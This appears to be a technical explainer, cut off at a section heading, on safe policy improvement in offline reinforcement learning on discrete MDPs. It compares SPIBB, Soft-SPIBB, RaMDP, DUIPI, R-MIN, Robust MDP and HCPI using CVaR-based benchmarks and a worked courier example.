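# Benchmarks of Safe Policy Improvement Algorithms on Discrete Markov Decision Processes

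## What safe policy improvement is and how it is tested

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. In SPI, the program cannot experiment. It gets a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, along with the rule that produced those decisions, called the baseline policy. It has to return a new rule that is very probably no worse than the baseline. Learning from a fixed record is called offline, or batch, reinforcement learning.

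The problem arises where a bad policy update would take a long time to notice or be hard to undo. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment can take years to show, and software on many separate devices that cannot be patched quickly. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) considers industrial control, such as that of gas turbines, where trying out actions on the running machine could be dangerous.

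Most of the theory covers only discrete problems, which have finitely many states and actions. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees largely concern offline, tabular learning, where a table can hold one value for every state and action. Small discrete problems are also convenient for testing, because an experimenter who knows the whole environment can calculate exactly how good any policy is.

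### The model and the data

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, rewards R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In an invented example, a courier with one parcel can be in three states, which are the depot, the customer's door and a ditch. At the depot, the courier chooses between the main road and a shortcut. The main road leads to the door with probability 0.2; otherwise traffic sends the courier back to the depot to choose again. The shortcut leads to the door with probability 0.3 and into the ditch with probability 0.7. The trip ends at the door or in the ditch. Reaching the door gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0.

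The return of a trip is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.95, a delivery on the first attempt gives a return of 1, on the second 0.95, and on the third about 0.90. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its performance ρ(π, M) is the expected return from the starting state in the MDP M. The performance V of "always take the road" satisfies V = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 × V, which gives 0.833. "Always take the shortcut" has a performance of 0.3, so the road is optimal. Suppose the courier's existing habit, the baseline policy π_b, is to take the road on 99% of decisions and the shortcut on 1%. Its performance is 0.812, slightly below the optimum.

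The courier makes 20 trips under the baseline and logs the state, action, reward and next state at every step. A typical log holds 96 decisions, of which 95 are attempts at the road and one is the shortcut. The estimated model built from this log is an MDP whose transition probabilities are the observed frequencies and whose rewards are the observed averages. If 19 of the 95 road attempts got through, the estimated probability of getting through is 19/95 = 0.2, which happens to be the true value. The estimate for the shortcut rests on a single observation, so it can only be 0 or 1.

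### Why Basic RL goes wrong

Basic RL computes the optimal policy of the estimated model and ignores how little data the model may be based on. If the courier's one try at the shortcut ended in the ditch, the shortcut looks worthless and Basic RL chooses the road. If it ended at the door, the shortcut never fails in the estimated model. Its estimated value is then 1, against 0.833 for the road, so Basic RL always chooses it, and the true return drops from 0.812 to 0.3.

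This happens for about 13% of all 20-trip logs. The figure is only about 6% with 5 trips, because most such logs contain no shortcut at all, and well under 1% with 200 trips. More data can therefore make Basic RL worse before it makes it better. The danger arises when an action goes from no observations to one or two. Implementations are usually cautious about actions that never appear in the data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) disables them in the estimated model, and Laroche and colleagues start them at the lowest possible value, having found that an optimistic starting value gave awful results. But if an action appears once, Basic RL assumes it will always have the outcome it had that time.

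A real test environment has many rarely tried actions, which makes the problem considerably worse. If the depot had ten shortcuts like this one, each tried once, the chance that at least one would look perfect is 97%. Basic RL would then choose that shortcut, because it picks the action with the highest estimate, and the highest estimates among barely tried actions are mostly due to luck. Laroche and colleagues give this explanation for Basic RL's poor worst-case results in their own tests, some of which used very large datasets. Their baseline performed some actions so rarely that even a large dataset held only one or two examples of them.

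The error can also spread to other states. Algorithms of this family compute the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, an operation called a Bellman backup. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how errors in the estimates for actions that are rare in the data spread through these backups. If the courier's map had a village one step before the depot, the village would get a value of 0.95 because of the phantom shortcut, and Basic RL would start sending the courier there from elsewhere.

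### The guarantee

An SPI algorithm is supposed to rule such accidents out, up to a stated tolerance. Write M* for the true environment. The guarantee for the new policy π is

P( ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the largest acceptable loss and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger one. With ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the courier's new policy must be worth at least 0.762 for at least 95% of possible logs. Basic RL on 20 trips fails this requirement because 13% of logs lead it to a policy worth 0.3.

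Definitions of safety differ in what the probability ranges over. In an early paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) call an algorithm safe if its probability of proposing a policy that performs below a chosen level is at most δ. They distinguish this from calling a particular policy safe, which they treat as a statement about our belief given the data, since the policy itself either meets the level or doesn't. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian form of the criterion, in which the probability ranges over the environments that might have produced the data. The experiments correspond to the first definition, because they measure an algorithm's performance over many random datasets, with the environment either fixed or drawn from a known generator.

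The usual proof puts a margin of error around the estimated model. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) presents the general case. For each state-action pair, the proof sets a maximum distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities, so that the true MDP lies within all these margins with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy that is at most ζ worse than the baseline in every MDP within the margins is then at most ζ worse in the true one, with the same probability. The margins shrink as observations accumulate. After one trip down the shortcut, the margin still includes nearly all possible transition probabilities, so a cautious algorithm has no grounds for recommending that route. The proofs require so many observations that researchers commonly set the required number by hand instead.

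An algorithm that always returns the baseline unchanged satisfies the definition, so a guarantee alone doesn't show that a method is useful, and a test must also measure improvement. "Safe" here means only "no worse than the baseline, within ζ". Scholl and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning; it can also refer to careful exploration or to the randomness of the environment itself, whereas SPI deals with uncertainty about the environment's parameters.

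Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) state in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the baseline is assumed to be safe and that the guarantee does not keep the new policy out of dangerous states. In the courier example, the baseline takes the shortcut on 1% of decisions, and about 3% of its trips end in the ditch. A policy that took the shortcut on 3% of decisions would end up there on about 9% of trips, yet its return of 0.77 would satisfy the guarantee with ζ = 0.05. If people get hurt in the ditch, the reward function has to reflect that, or the algorithm needs a separate constraint.

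### The test protocol

A theorem of this kind says little about how an algorithm behaves on a dataset of ordinary size. For that, researchers run simulations, and since 2019 they have mostly followed the same procedure:

1. Choose an environment whose transition probabilities are fully known to the experimenter, and a baseline policy for it. Some benchmarks generate a new environment for every run.
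2. Let the baseline act in the environment until the dataset has the desired size.
3. Hand the dataset and the baseline to each algorithm, which returns one policy. The algorithm does not see the true transition probabilities.
4. Calculate the expected return of that policy in the true environment.
5. Go back and draw a fresh dataset, thousands of times over.
6. For each algorithm and each dataset size, report the mean over all runs and the average over the worst runs.

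Laroche and colleagues used 100,000 runs, Scholl and colleagues 10,000 and Galesloot and colleagues 1,000.

Small, known environments allow exact evaluation in the fourth step. For a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a system of linear equations, one per state, so the experimenter can compute the expected return without simulation. Any difference between runs then comes from the dataset, or from the environment if that changes too, rather than from chance in the evaluation. In the one continuous task that Laroche and colleagues tried, a simulated helicopter, evaluation was inexact, and even the unchanged baseline appeared to do better in some runs than in others.

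The average over the worst runs is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure borrowed from finance. The 1%-CVaR is the mean performance of the worst 1% of runs. It averages 1,000 policies when there are 100,000 runs, but only ten when there are 1,000, so one very bad policy can then change it considerably. The 100%-CVaR is the ordinary mean. In the courier example with 20 trips, Basic RL has a mean of about 0.76 and a 1%-CVaR of 0.3, because the courier commits to the shortcut in all of the worst runs.

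Each run contributes one number, the expected return of the policy it produced, which already averages over the variation between individual episodes. A low 1%-CVaR therefore means that some datasets led the algorithm to bad policies, not that a typical policy has some bad episodes.

Returns from different environments are not comparable as they stand, so many of the experiments use normalised performance:

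( ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) ) / ( ρ(π*, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) ),

where π* is the optimal policy. The baseline scores 0 and the optimum scores 1. Anything negative is worse than the baseline, and there is no comparable floor at −1. The scale depends heavily on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. The courier's baseline is only 0.02 short of the optimum, so the shortcut policy scores about −24. The same effect can make a mild loss look alarming. If a baseline sits nine tenths of the way from the uniform random policy to the optimal one, a score of −0.5 means that the new policy sits at 85% of the way, and Laroche and colleagues say of just such a score that it is still a good performance.

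### From CVaR to a failure rate

The SPI guarantee limits how often an algorithm fails, whereas CVaR also depends on how badly it fails. This makes CVaR attractive as a measure of risk, and *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) points out that it accounts for the size of rare large losses, which a plain quantile ignores. If, for example, the CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is above the required performance, then fewer than 5% of runs failed. But a CVaR below that level does not show that more than 5% failed, because a few very bad runs can pull the average down.

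If the 1%-CVaR is at or above the baseline, fewer than 1% of runs fell below the baseline. Had every run in the worst 1% fallen below it, their average would have too, so at least one of them did not, and neither did any run ranked higher. The same reasoning applies to the 0.1%-CVaR, which Laroche and colleagues also report for some experiments, and to the line at ζ below the baseline, which is the one that matters for the guarantee.

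If the 1%-CVaR is below the baseline, at least one run failed, but there is almost no information about how many others did. For example, an algorithm that sends the courier down the main road in 499 of 500 runs and down the shortcut in the other would have a 1%-CVaR of 0.727, well below the baseline's 0.812, with a failure rate of 0.2%. A second algorithm that returns a policy worth 0.727 in a tenth of its runs and the optimal policy in the rest would have the same 1%-CVaR and also a mean above the baseline, but it would fail fifty times as often.

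*Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) notes that CVaR is stated in terms of quantiles when the user may want a probability. It adopts a proposal by Rockafellar and Royset to invert CVaR by widening the tail until its average equals the threshold, then taking the tail's width as the probability. Engineers call the result the buffered probability of failure. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) splits it into the probability of failure plus the probability of near-failure, so it can overstate the failure rate but not understate it. The overstatement can be large. For the first of the two imaginary algorithms, the buffered probability is about 5%, while the true failure rate is 0.2%.

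Counting the policies that fell short is simpler, because the experimenter already has the exact return of every policy. Thomas and colleagues did something similar for the statistical bounds behind their method. They computed nominal 95% lower bounds on the mean of a skewed distribution 100,000 times and recorded how often each type of bound was wrong. The most conservative type was never wrong, although a 5% error rate was allowed.

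An algorithm that never fails in a test may still fail occasionally. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for studies in which no patient suffered the side effect. With 95% confidence, zero failures therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3% for 1,000 runs, 0.03% for 10,000 and 0.003% for 100,000. Each limit applies only to the environment, baseline and dataset size tested, since a different baseline or a smaller dataset can change the failure rate greatly.

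## The algorithms under comparison

Most of the algorithms in these experiments are variants of policy iteration, a standard method for solving an MDP. Policy iteration starts from some policy and alternates between evaluating and improving it. The evaluation step calculates Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. The improvement step changes the policy to take the action with the highest Q in each state. Once the policy stops changing, it is optimal. Basic RL runs this procedure on the estimated model.

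A designer can build caution into either the evaluation step or the improvement step, and Scholl and colleagues classify the algorithms accordingly. Value-penalising methods lower the values of uncertain actions, usually in the evaluation step. Policy-restricting methods limit which policies the improvement step may return. The table summarises each method.

| Algorithm | Treatment of a rarely observed action | Proof of safety |
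|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | Uses the estimate as it is | None |
| RaMDP | Subtracts a penalty from its reward | For the original, not for the version in the benchmarks |
| DUIPI | Subtracts a multiple of the value's estimated standard deviation | Approximate |
| R-MIN | Gives it the worst possible value | None |
| Π_b-SPIBB | Keeps the baseline's probability for it | Yes |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | Lets its probability fall but not rise | None |
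| Exact- and Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Allows small changes within an error budget | Claimed, later refuted |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Same budget, plus a check against observed returns | Yes |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Same budget, but only increases count towards it | None |
| Robust MDP | Assumes the worst plausible outcome | Only with a safety test that the benchmarks left out |
| HCPI | Rejects a new policy whose estimated return is too uncertain | For the original, not for the version in the benchmarks |

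Laroche and colleagues illustrate how differently these methods behave with a single state that has four actions, whose estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The baseline takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so its estimated value is 2.6. The first and last actions are under-observed. Suppose the dataset contains 4 observations of each of those two and 100 of each of the others. Basic RL always takes the fourth action because it has the highest estimated value, even though that estimate comes from only 4 observations.

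### Penalising uncertain values

Reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP) lowers the reward of every action according to how rarely it appears in the data, and then solves the resulting MDP in the usual way. The adjusted reward is

R̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − κ/√N(s,a),

where R̂ is the average observed reward, N(s,a) is the number of observations and κ is a constant that the user sets. The square root is there because the error of an average shrinks at that rate. Rewards feed into the values of earlier states, so an action also loses value if it leads to a part of the environment with little data.

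In the four-action state, the penalty is κ/2 for the fourth action and κ/10 for the third. If we ignore penalties in later states, the two actions have equal value when 4 − 0.5κ = 3 − 0.1κ, which gives κ = 2.5. As κ rises past 2.5, RaMDP switches from always taking the fourth action to always taking the third. It does not use the baseline's probabilities to make this choice.

RaMDP is based on a reward penalty that Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) derived in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. The penalty is γR_max/(1−γ) × e(s,a), where R_max is the largest possible reward and e(s,a) is a bound on the distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities. They proved that, as long as the error bounds hold, no policy has a higher return in the model with penalized rewards than in reality. Their algorithm returns the new policy only if its return in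 the penalized model exceeds the highest return that the baseline could have in any plausible model. Otherwise, it returns the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues put RaMDP's theoretical penalty at 100/√N for their settings, which is enormous in environments where the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal. They replaced the 100 with the adjustable parameter κ and settled on a value thousands of times smaller. The safety test failed every time, so they reported RaMDP's results without it, which makes the version they evaluated a heuristic.

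RaMDP's penalty depends only on the number of observations, but some actions need fewer than others. If an action nearly always has the same outcome, a handful of observations may be enough to judge it. Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration (DUIPI), which Schneegass and colleagues published in 2010, takes this into account by estimating a variance for each action value. It uses a standard approximation for the variance of a function f of several uncertain quantities X₁, X₂ and so on:

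Var f ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂Xᵢ)² Var Xᵢ.

Here the function is the Bellman backup,

Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) [R̂(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)],

where V(s′) is the average of the action values in the next state s′, weighted by the policy. Putting the backup into the approximation gives

Var Q(s,a) ≈ Σ_s′ { γ²P̂² Var V(s′) + [R̂ + γV(s′)]² Var P̂ + P̂² Var R̂ }.

The first term passes on the uncertainty about the next state's value, the second covers uncertainty about where the action leads, and the third covers uncertainty about the reward. DUIPI repeats this calculation alongside each ordinary backup, so uncertainty spreads backwards through the environment in the same way as value does. The improvement step then uses

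Q_u(s,a) = Q(s,a) − ξ√Var Q(s,a),

where the user sets ξ. If the action values followed a normal distribution, ξ = 2.33 would put the true value above Q_u with 99% probability.

That guarantee is only approximate, because DUIPI assumes normality, uses a first-order approximation of the variance, and ignores correlations between the estimates, which is what "diagonal" means. A version with the full covariance matrix exists but is much slower. According to Scholl and colleagues, the correlations made a difference in a problem with 6 states and 2 actions but not in one with 18 states and 4 actions. They chose the diagonal version because their environments were larger than both.

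DUIPI gets the variances of the transition probabilities from a Bayesian prior, so it has estimated transition probabilities even for actions that never occur in the data, and it sometimes chose such actions. Scholl and colleagues added a check that sets the probability of choosing any unobserved action to zero where possible. This improved performance so much that they report results only for the version with this check.

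R-MIN is cruder. It reverses R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that gives rarely visited actions the highest possible value so that the learner will try them. Scholl and colleagues wanted the opposite effect and so set

Q(s,a) = R_min/(1−γ) whenever N(s,a) ≤ N∧,

where R_min is the lowest possible reward and N∧ is a count threshold. All other actions get their ordinary estimated value. The expression R_min/(1−γ) is the return from receiving the worst reward forever, and no policy in any MDP with those rewards can do worse. R-MIN has to apply the rule in every round of evaluation, since a single correction at the end would leave the values of earlier states too high. In the courier example, the lowest reward is 0, so a shortcut with one lucky observation would be worth 0 and the courier would stay on the road.

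With any threshold from 4 to 99, R-MIN always takes the third of the four actions, whose estimated value of 3 is based on 100 observations. This policy can still be worse than the baseline, because the fourth action's true value could be higher or lower than its estimate. If it were really 8, the baseline would be worth 3.4, because it takes that action a fifth of the time, and R-MIN's policy would be worth only 3. RaMDP with a large κ would make the same mistake. Penalizing uncertain values does not prevent a policy from falling below the baseline by avoiding an uncertain action that the baseline was right to take.

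### Falling back on the baseline: SPIBB

Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB) deals with this problem by treating the baseline as the default. Laroche and colleagues first collect the state-action pairs with too few observations to pass the count threshold N∧ into the bootstrapped set B. Their main algorithm, Π_b-SPIBB, then looks for the best policy in the estimated model subject to

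π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) for every (s,a) in B.

In each state, the improvement step copies the baseline's probabilities for the bootstrapped actions and gives the remaining probability to the other action with the highest estimated value. In the four-action state, the first and fourth actions keep 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining 0.7 goes to the third action, which has a higher estimate than the second. The new policy is (0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2), with an estimated value of 3.0. The first and fourth actions contribute as much to this policy as to the baseline in this state, whatever their true values.

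Π_b-SPIBB bootstraps no pairs when the threshold is zero, which makes it equivalent to Basic RL, and it returns the baseline when the threshold is infinite. It adds little computation because each improvement step goes through the actions only once.

The safety proof depends on regrouping the steps of an episode. When the policy takes a well-observed action and then follows the baseline through rarely observed ones until its next free choice, Laroche and colleagues treat the whole stretch as one long action. Because the baseline also collected the data, the dataset contains enough samples of the stretch, even if some steps inside it are rare. The estimated model is therefore reasonably accurate about every choice that Π_b-SPIBB can make. The algorithm could have returned the baseline itself, so the policy it chooses is at least as good as the baseline in the estimated model and, with high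 probability, not much worse in the true one. The bound on this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N∧.

An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues gives a similar bound for Basic RL, but that bound depends on the largest error in the model, so a single unobserved action makes it useless. In SPIBB the user picks the threshold, and gaps in the data only reduce the number of state-action pairs where the policy can change.

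The second version, Π≤b-SPIBB, replaces the equality with an inequality:

π(a|s) ≤ π_b(a|s) for every (s,a) in B.

The algorithm can now drop an uncertain action that looks bad, but it still can't take such an action more often than the baseline does. The improvement step goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. A bootstrapped action gets at most its baseline probability, and the first well-observed action gets everything that is left. In the example, the policy is (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2), with an estimated value of 3.2. If all the actions in a state are bootstrapped, the algorithm copies the baseline there, because no action can lose probability unless another gains it.

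Unlike Π_b-SPIBB, Π≤b-SPIBB has no safety proof, and the example shows how it can fail. It drops the first action based on four observations. If that action were worth 8, the baseline would be worth 3.3, Π≤b-SPIBB's policy 3.2, and Π_b-SPIBB's policy 3.7. In the experiments, though, Π≤b-SPIBB usually did better than Π_b-SPIBB. Both versions prevent the more harmful error of committing to a rare action whose value is overestimated.

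### An error budget instead of a threshold: Soft-SPIBB

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB treats an action with 9 observations as unknown and one with 11 as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cut-off with a budget. Their Soft-SPIBB algorithms may change the probability of any action, but in each state the changes must satisfy

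Σ_a e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Here e(s,a) measures the uncertainty about an action and ε is the budget. One of their two error functions is

e_Q(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) × log(2|S||A|/δ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The other, e_P, is larger because it bounds the error in a whole set of transition probabilities, and it has an additional factor of 2^|S| inside the logarithm. Either way, the error is a constant divided by √N, and a change to that constant has the same effect as a change to ε. In practice, then, δ and ε are two handles on the same setting.

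With the constant set to 1, the errors for the four-action state are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Moving probability m from one action to another uses m times the sum of their errors, and the total budget in this example is ε = 0.1.

Approx-Soft-SPIBB spends the budget in a fixed order. It takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the action with the largest gain in value per unit of error, and then moves on to the next-worst action:

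1. The first action has the lowest value. Moving its probability to the second, third or fourth action would gain 1, 2 or 3 in value. Divided by the receiving action's error, this is 10, 20 or 6, so the third action gets it. The move of 0.1 costs 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.06, and 0.04 of the budget is left.
2. The second action is next. The ratios are 10 for the third action and 4 for the fourth, so the third wins again. Each unit of probability costs 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the remaining budget pays for a move of 0.2.

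The result is (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2), with an estimated value of 3.0. Π_b-SPIBB's policy has the same value, but the two algorithms make different changes. Approx-Soft-SPIBB removes all the probability from the under-observed first action, whose probability Π_b-SPIBB could not change, and runs out of budget after removing half the probability from the well-observed second action.

Exact-Soft-SPIBB finds the best policy that the budget allows. The absolute values in the constraint are awkward for a standard solver, so Nadjahi and colleagues introduce an extra variable z for each action. They require π − π_b ≤ z and π_b − π ≤ z, and limit the sum of e × z to ε. This turns each improvement step into a linear program, which they solve with the simplex algorithm. In the four-action state, the exact solution is about (0.07, 0, 0.73, 0.2), with a value of 3.07. It removes all probability from the second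 action first, because moving probability between two well-observed actions uses little of the budget. The approximate version does not do this because its ratio leaves out the error of the action that loses probability.

The difference between the exact and approximate versions is small here and was small in the experiments, although the exact version took much longer to run. Scholl and colleagues had numerical problems with the exact version and left it out of their tests. The approximate version can cycle between two or more policies without settling. Nadjahi and colleagues prevent this by accepting a change only if it does not lower the current estimated value of the state.

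Π_b-SPIBB is the special case of Soft-SPIBB in which the error is infinite for every bootstrapped action and ε/2 for every other action. The infinite error keeps the probabilities of bootstrapped actions the same as in the behavior policy. The constraint never limits the other actions, because the absolute changes in a state's action probabilities cannot add up to more than 2.

Nadjahi and colleagues presented Exact-Soft-SPIBB and Approx-Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, but their two theorems don't prove this. One applies only to policies with an additional property, which the algorithms don't enforce when they run for more than one improvement step. The other needs an assumption that Scholl and colleagues later showed to be false in general.

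Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is the repaired algorithm. "Adv" stands for advantageous, the name of the missing property. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ_a Q̂_D(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σ_a Q̂_D(s,a) π_b(a|s),

where Q̂_D(s,a) is the average return that the baseline actually obtained in the data after taking action a in state s. Scholl and colleagues use these observed averages because the statistical result behind the proof, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to averages of independent, bounded quantities. They saw no way to apply it to values calculated from an estimated model. Provided the observed returns are independent, the new policy's value in any state falls short of the baseline's by at most εG_max/(1−γ), with probability 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible return in absolute terms.

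In the four-action state, the additional condition makes no difference if the observed averages are also 1, 2, 3 and 4, since the new policy's value of 3.0 is more than the baseline's 2.6. But suppose the third action leads to a state that is valuable only under the new policy, and the baseline's returns after that action averaged 1. By the observed averages, the baseline is then worth 2.0 and the policy (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2) only 1.8, so the algorithm has to reject that policy. The condition can therefore block improvements that depend on changes in other states. Nadjahi and colleagues had already called it a strong constraint that leads to conservative solutions.

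Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB relaxes the budget in the same way that Π≤b-SPIBB relaxes Π_b-SPIBB. Only increases in probability count towards it:

Σ_a e(s,a) max{0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)} ≤ ε.

The policy that Π≤b-SPIBB chose, (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2), violates the original constraint. The terms for the first three actions are 0.5 × 0.1, 0.1 × 0.4 and 0.1 × 0.5, which add up to 0.14, above the budget of 0.1. The Lower constraint counts only the third action's increase, so the total is 0.05 and the policy is allowed. The remaining 0.05 would also allow moving 0.125 of probability from the third action to the fourth. Π≤b-SPIBB can never do that, because it never raises the probability of an under-observed action. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is a heuristic like Π≤b-SPIBB, and the same kind of unlucky estimate can mislead it.

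### Planning for the worst plausible model: Robust MDP and ARBRM

Robust MDP considers the set Ξ of all models within the margins of error e(s,a) around the estimated one, and returns the policy with the best worst case:

π_R = argmax_π min_{M∈Ξ} ρ(π, M).

The set can be too large to be useful. Each margin limits the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. That sum can never exceed 2, so a margin of 2 or more rules nothing out. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, the usual formula gives a margin above 2 for every state-action pair with 12 or fewer observations. For all those pairs, the algorithm has to treat the action as leading to the worst state in the environment.

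Petrik and colleagues prove that this method is safe if the algorithm returns π_R only when π_R's worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return, and returns the baseline otherwise. This test is harsh because it compares the two policies in different models. Even the baseline usually fails it when compared with itself. In one of their examples, both policies pass through a state whose outcome is either very good or very bad, and the better policy earns 1 more along the way. The better policy's return is 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10, so the test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the better policy. π_R always failed the test in the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, so they reported its results without the test.

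The obvious remedy is to compare both policies in the same model, and Petrik and colleagues proposed exactly that:

π_S = argmax_π min_{M∈Ξ} ( ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ).

The baseline scores zero on this criterion, so the best policy is never worse than the baseline in any plausible model. The best policy sometimes has to be randomised. In another of their examples, there are two plausible models. One action beats the baseline by 1 in the first model and equals it in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected improvement of one half.

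The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known or expected. Petrik and colleagues therefore offer an approximation, Approximate Robust Baseline Regret Minimization (ARBRM). It assumes that the estimated transition probabilities are exactly right for the actions the baseline takes. The baseline's return is then the same in every plausible model, and the problem reduces to an ordinary Robust MDP.

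ARBRM seems a natural competitor to SPIBB because it also falls back on the baseline where the data are poor. Laroche and colleagues left it out of their benchmarks for three reasons. First, their baselines took every action at least occasionally, so ARBRM would have assigned no uncertainty anywhere and reduced to Basic RL. Second, it needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee, and that test consistently failed. Third, it is too slow for the number of runs that a worst-case measure requires. Petrik and colleagues had averaged 40 runs in one experiment and 5 in another, too few to measure performance in the worst 1%. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how ARBRM would perform with the deterministic baselines it was designed for.

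The classification of Robust MDP is debatable. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier paper by Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, counts it as policy-restricting. But Robust MDP refers to the baseline only in the safety test, and taking the worst plausible model lowers the value of uncertain actions much as a penalty would. Petrik and colleagues prove that, with the theoretical penalty, a policy's return in RaMDP is never higher than its worst-case return in Robust MDP. In that sense, RaMDP is a more pessimistic form of the same idea that needs less computation. Laroche and colleagues also found that the two fail in the same way on the gridworld, where both can end up avoiding the goal.

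### Testing a policy before adopting it: HCPI

High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI) is the only method here that can judge a policy without estimating the environment's transition probabilities. Thomas and colleagues reserve a fifth of the recorded episodes for finding a promising candidate policy and use the rest to test it. The test asks what return the candidate would have had, given episodes that the baseline generated. It answers by importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each episode by the weight

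w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t).

HCPI gives an episode more weight if the candidate policy would have been more likely than the baseline to take the actions in it. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance. HCPI then calculates a lower confidence bound on that performance and rejects the candidate if the bound is below the required level.

The weights can be extreme. Suppose the courier's candidate policy always takes the shortcut, and that in one of 20 recorded trips the courier took it straight away and got through. The baseline takes the shortcut with probability 0.01, so this trip has a weight of 100. The other 19 trips include the road and have a weight of 0. The estimated return is 100/20 = 5, although no trip can return more than 1. The weights vary so much that a 95% lower bound from Student's t-test is about −3.6, and HCPI rejects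 the candidate. A candidate that always takes the road would have much steadier weights, close to 1 for most trips. HCPI is therefore better at approving small changes, and the candidates are usually mixtures of a new policy and the old one. Long episodes make the weights even more variable because they multiply at every step. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data required can grow exponentially with an episode's length.

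The strength of HCPI's guarantee depends on the type of bound. Thomas and colleagues offer a concentration inequality, which needs no further assumptions about the distribution of the weighted returns, and two tighter bounds, based on the t-test and statistical bootstrapping (a resampling method unrelated to SPIBB's use of the word). They call HCPI "safe" with the concentration inequality but only "semi-safe" with the tighter bounds, which rely on reasonable but false assumptions. Laroche and colleagues chose the t-test because they found the concentration inequality too conservative and bootstrapping too slow.

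In the original HCPI, Thomas and colleagues test only one candidate on the reserved data, because each additional candidate gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. Laroche and colleagues instead evaluate a series of mixtures, from the new policy alone to the baseline alone in steps of a tenth, and return the one with the highest lower bound. They also tuned the confidence level for performance and chose 10%, whereas a user who cared about safety would ask for 95% or more. The HCPI curves in their figures therefore show the results of a cautious heuristic that kept little of the original guarantee. Scholl and colleagues left both HCPI and Robust MDP out of the 2022 experiments because of their poor results in 2019.

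## The 5×5 gridworld experiment of 2019

Laroche and colleagues first compared these algorithms on a 5×5 grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the top right corner by moving up, down, left or right. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.75, to each side with probability 0.1, and backwards with probability 0.05. An agent that runs into the outer wall stays where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0.

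The shortest route takes 8 moves. With γ = 0.95, an agent whose moves never failed would have a return of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. Because moves do fail, the optimal policy has an expected return of about 0.6, the return for reaching the goal on the eleventh move. The baseline's expected return is about 0.4, equivalent to arriving on the nineteenth.

Laroche and colleagues used datasets of ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories (recorded episodes), and repeated the experiment 100,000 times. With so many runs, the error bars were too small to draw, and they regard any visible difference in the curves as significant.

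Both SPIBB variants improved on the baseline on average while remaining safe in the worst 1% of runs, as measured by 1%-CVaR. RaMDP also worked well once its penalty was tuned, although it was unsafe on very small datasets. HCPI did worse than SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs. Basic RL did not improve steadily with more data, and its 1%-CVaR remained below the baseline even on large datasets. Robust MDP did worse than Basic RL on both measures, and its 1%-CVaR was too low to fit on the chart.

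### Why more data did not make Basic RL safe

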